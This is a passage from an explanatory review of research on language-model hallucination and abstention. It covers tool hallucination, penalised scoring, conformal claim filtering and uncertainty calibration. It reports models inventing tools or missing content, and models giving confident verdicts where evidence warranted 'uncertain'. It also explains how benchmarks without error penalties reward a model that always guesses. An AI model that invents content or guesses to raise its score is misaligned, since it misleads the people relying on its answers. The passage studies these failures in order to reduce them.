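| Reasoning version after preference training | 55.8% | 71.4% | 0.34 |

Yin and colleagues attribute the jump to the reasoning step, because the two training runs were otherwise the same. But the model trained with reasoning also learned far more about using tools, as its score of 0.45 shows, and a model that has learned that calling tools helps may call them when it shouldn't. Their other experiments favor the reasoning explanation. Training on school mathematics, without any tools, also raised both hallucination rates. Turning on Qwen3-8B's reasoning mode raised the hallucination rate from 36.2% to 56.8% when the model had an irrelevant tool, but only from 4.1% to 5.4%, about four more cases, when it had no tool.

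The prompt warning against using tools the model had not been given had almost no effect. It only forbade a behavior, whereas the sentence that worked so well for Sethi and colleagues gave the model something to write when a retrieval failed. This may explain the different results, although the models also differed.

Preference training shows the model pairs of responses and trains it to favor the better one. Here the better response stated that a tool was missing or, when the tool was available, used it correctly. This training substantially reduced hallucinations but lowered the tool-use score by about a quarter. The resulting model still scored higher on tool use than the original model, but it also hallucinated more.

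The paper concludes that reducing hallucination "unavoidably degrades utility", but it tested only two remedies on one small model, which is too little evidence for that claim. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed both versions in 96.7% of AgentAbstain's task pairs on inadequate tools, so a capable model can evidently use tools when it has them and admit when it lacks them.

Models can also invent tools or content when a prompt depends on something that is missing. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, describes 500 prompts that need unavailable tools and 500 with missing attachments or unfilled placeholders. In at least one of the two sets, the model avoided inventing tools or content on only 84.8% of the prompts, so even a strong 2026 model invents them fairly often when a test is designed to provoke it.

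According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a newer model, the model should fill routine gaps from context, ask when the answer could change the outcome, and wait for a reply before consequential decisions. The policy is sensible, but the description does not include how often the model follows it. The policy is also hard to apply. In the invoice question, assuming "thirty days" looks like filling a routine gap, but it changes the amount overdue by 800 euros.

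### When a guess pays

Many benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under that rule a guess can only help, so a model that always guesses will outscore one that admits ignorance. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), a paper from OpenAI, proposes that tests state a confidence target t and subtract t/(1 − t) points for each error. If p is the chance that an answer is right, the expected score for answering is

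$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

Saying "I don't know" scores zero, so answering pays only if p is greater than t.

For t = 0.75, an error loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. The penalty printed in the paper is 2, which would correspond to a target of two thirds. Suppose 60% of invoices without a due date turn out to be overdue. Calling the 800-euro invoice overdue would then score 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average, so the assistant should decline to answer. If the share were 90%, the average would be 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = +0.6, so the assistant should guess.

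The paper notes that the penalty should ideally reflect the harm an error does, but that this harm varies too much between users to build into a general test. The penalty is easier to set for a single pipeline. If the department thinks a wrongful reminder does three times as much harm as a justified one does good, its target is 0.75.

The rule has two limits for a pipeline that should stick to its evidence. It rewards correct answers whether or not they are grounded, so a model that is 90% sure from parametric memory should answer even if no tool result supports it. It also assumes that the model, or something else in the pipeline, can estimate p.

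### Conformal filtering

Conformal filtering does not need a good estimate of p. It splits an answer into claims, scores each one, and deletes those that score below a threshold. It sets the threshold using past questions whose claims people or a judge model have labeled.

For each of n past answers, the program finds S_i, the lowest threshold at which every remaining claim has support. It sorts these values and uses the k-th smallest as the threshold for new answers, where α is the acceptable error rate and the brackets mean rounding up:

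$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

If a new question resembles the old ones, the threshold it needs is equally likely to fall anywhere in the sorted list. The chance that it lies at or below the k-th value is therefore at least k/(n + 1), which gives

$$P(\text{every remaining claim has support}) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

The guarantee holds only if the labels are correct and the new questions are exchangeable with the old ones, which roughly means that they come from the same mix. It still holds when the scores are poor, but the filter then has to delete more claims. An answer with no claims left counts as a success because it contains nothing unsupported.

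Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested the method on answers built from up to three rounds of search. They used two older models, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o-mini, with 60 questions from each of three collections. They set the threshold on half the questions, tested it on the other half, and averaged the results over 100 random splits. Without filtering, between 55.6% and 76.0% of answers had every claim supported. Filtering with a target of 95% raised that share to between 95.8% and 97.2%.

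Most of that rise came from deletion. At the 95% target, the filter kept only 4.4% to 31.1% of the claims, and between 48.6% and 90.3% of the answers lost everything. The results for GPT-4o-mini include both the worst and the best case for claims kept:

| Questions | Target | Claims kept | Answers with anything left | Of those, fully supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (real web searches) | 80% | 44.7% | 64.6% | 70.3% |
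| | 90% | 19.7% | 32.0% | 73.9% |
| | 95% | 4.4% | 9.7% | 71.7% |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 80% | 81.4% | 92.6% | 80.7% |
| | 90% | 60.3% | 78.0% | 89.5% |
| | 95% | 31.1% | 48.4% | 95.1% |

A stricter target reduced the number of answers on both the trivia questions and the web searches, but it improved the remaining answers only on the trivia questions. At the 95% target, more than a quarter of the non-empty web-search answers contained an unsupported claim. The guarantee still held because about 90% of the answers were empty and so contained no unsupported claims.

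Two features of the test probably made the losses worse. With n = 30 and a 95% target, k is 30, so the threshold comes from the most troublesome of the 30 past answers. A larger set would make the threshold less dependent on a single bad answer. The score is also crude. For question x and retrieved documents D, the score of claim c is

$$R(c) = \max_{d \in D}\,\bigl[\text{sim}(x,d)\cdot \text{sim}(c,d)\bigr]_+$$

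where sim measures similarity of meaning and the plus sign replaces negative values with zero. "800 euros is overdue" and "800 euros is unpaid" are both very similar to the invoice record, but only one has support. A filter using this score could hardly separate them.

The guarantee can also fail when its assumptions don't hold. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) set the threshold with claims written by GPT-4 and applied it to claims from other models. The share of fully correct answers could then fall below the target, most clearly in mathematics. It also fell sharply when they replaced some true claims with plausible false ones. Adding enough false claims to the calibration data brought the share back to the target, but left many more answers empty. A pipeline would therefore need new calibration data whenever its model, its tools or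 its users' questions changed much.

### Whether stated uncertainty matches accuracy

An assistant that writes "probably overdue" still makes the claim but leaves the decision to the reader. Such statements are well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the claims that a model marks as 70% certain are true. In Basu's benchmark, NabaOS's trust ratings roughly tracked accuracy, but code assigns those ratings rather than the model, so the result doesn't show that a model's own use of "probably" would also track accuracy.

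Experiments by Chen and colleagues give some indirect evidence. They asked language models to rate their confidence in each claim and used the ratings as scores for the filter. Numerical ratings worked better than yes-or-no answers, and averaging several ratings helped. Larger models were not reliably better raters. A much smaller model, trained only to judge whether one text supports another, did as well or better using far less compute. Filtering only needs true claims to score higher than false ones, so these results don't show whether claims rated 80% certain are true 80% of the time. They do suggest that a pipeline should estimate uncertainty by comparing claims with the evidence rather than by asking the model to rate its own confidence. A specific statement such as "no due date on record" is also more useful to a reader than "probably", and code can check it.

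Models often fail to express uncertainty. *MOF-VERIFY* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gave ten models 117 statements about metal-organic frameworks, a class of porous materials, and asked for "yes", "no" or "uncertain". The correct label for 18 of the statements was "uncertain", because studies disagreed or the answer depended on conditions that the statement left out. The models answered "yes" or "no" to these 81% of the time.

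The share of unjustified verdicts rose when models had the decisive evidence. Averaged over the ten models, it was 77% from memory, 73% with search results and 94% with the evidence that experts had selected. Relevant material may make a model more likely to reach a verdict. With only 18 statements, some labels strongly affect these results, and at least one is debatable. The statement with that label claims that one measurement method established two findings, but the second finding needed an additional method, so "no" seems a fair answer.

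In Lee and colleagues' own system, a model reads the papers and proposes an answer, but fixed rules decide the final verdict, allowing "yes" or "no" only if the sources pass their checks and do not contradict each other. On a score that weights the three verdicts equally, the system averaged 58.6 out of 100 on these statements, compared with 49.2 for models with ordinary search and 56.3 for models answering from memory alone. Its advantage over memory almost disappears when GPT-4o, which did unusually badly from memory, is excluded. Lee and colleagues do not report how often their system still gives a verdict when it should say "uncertain".
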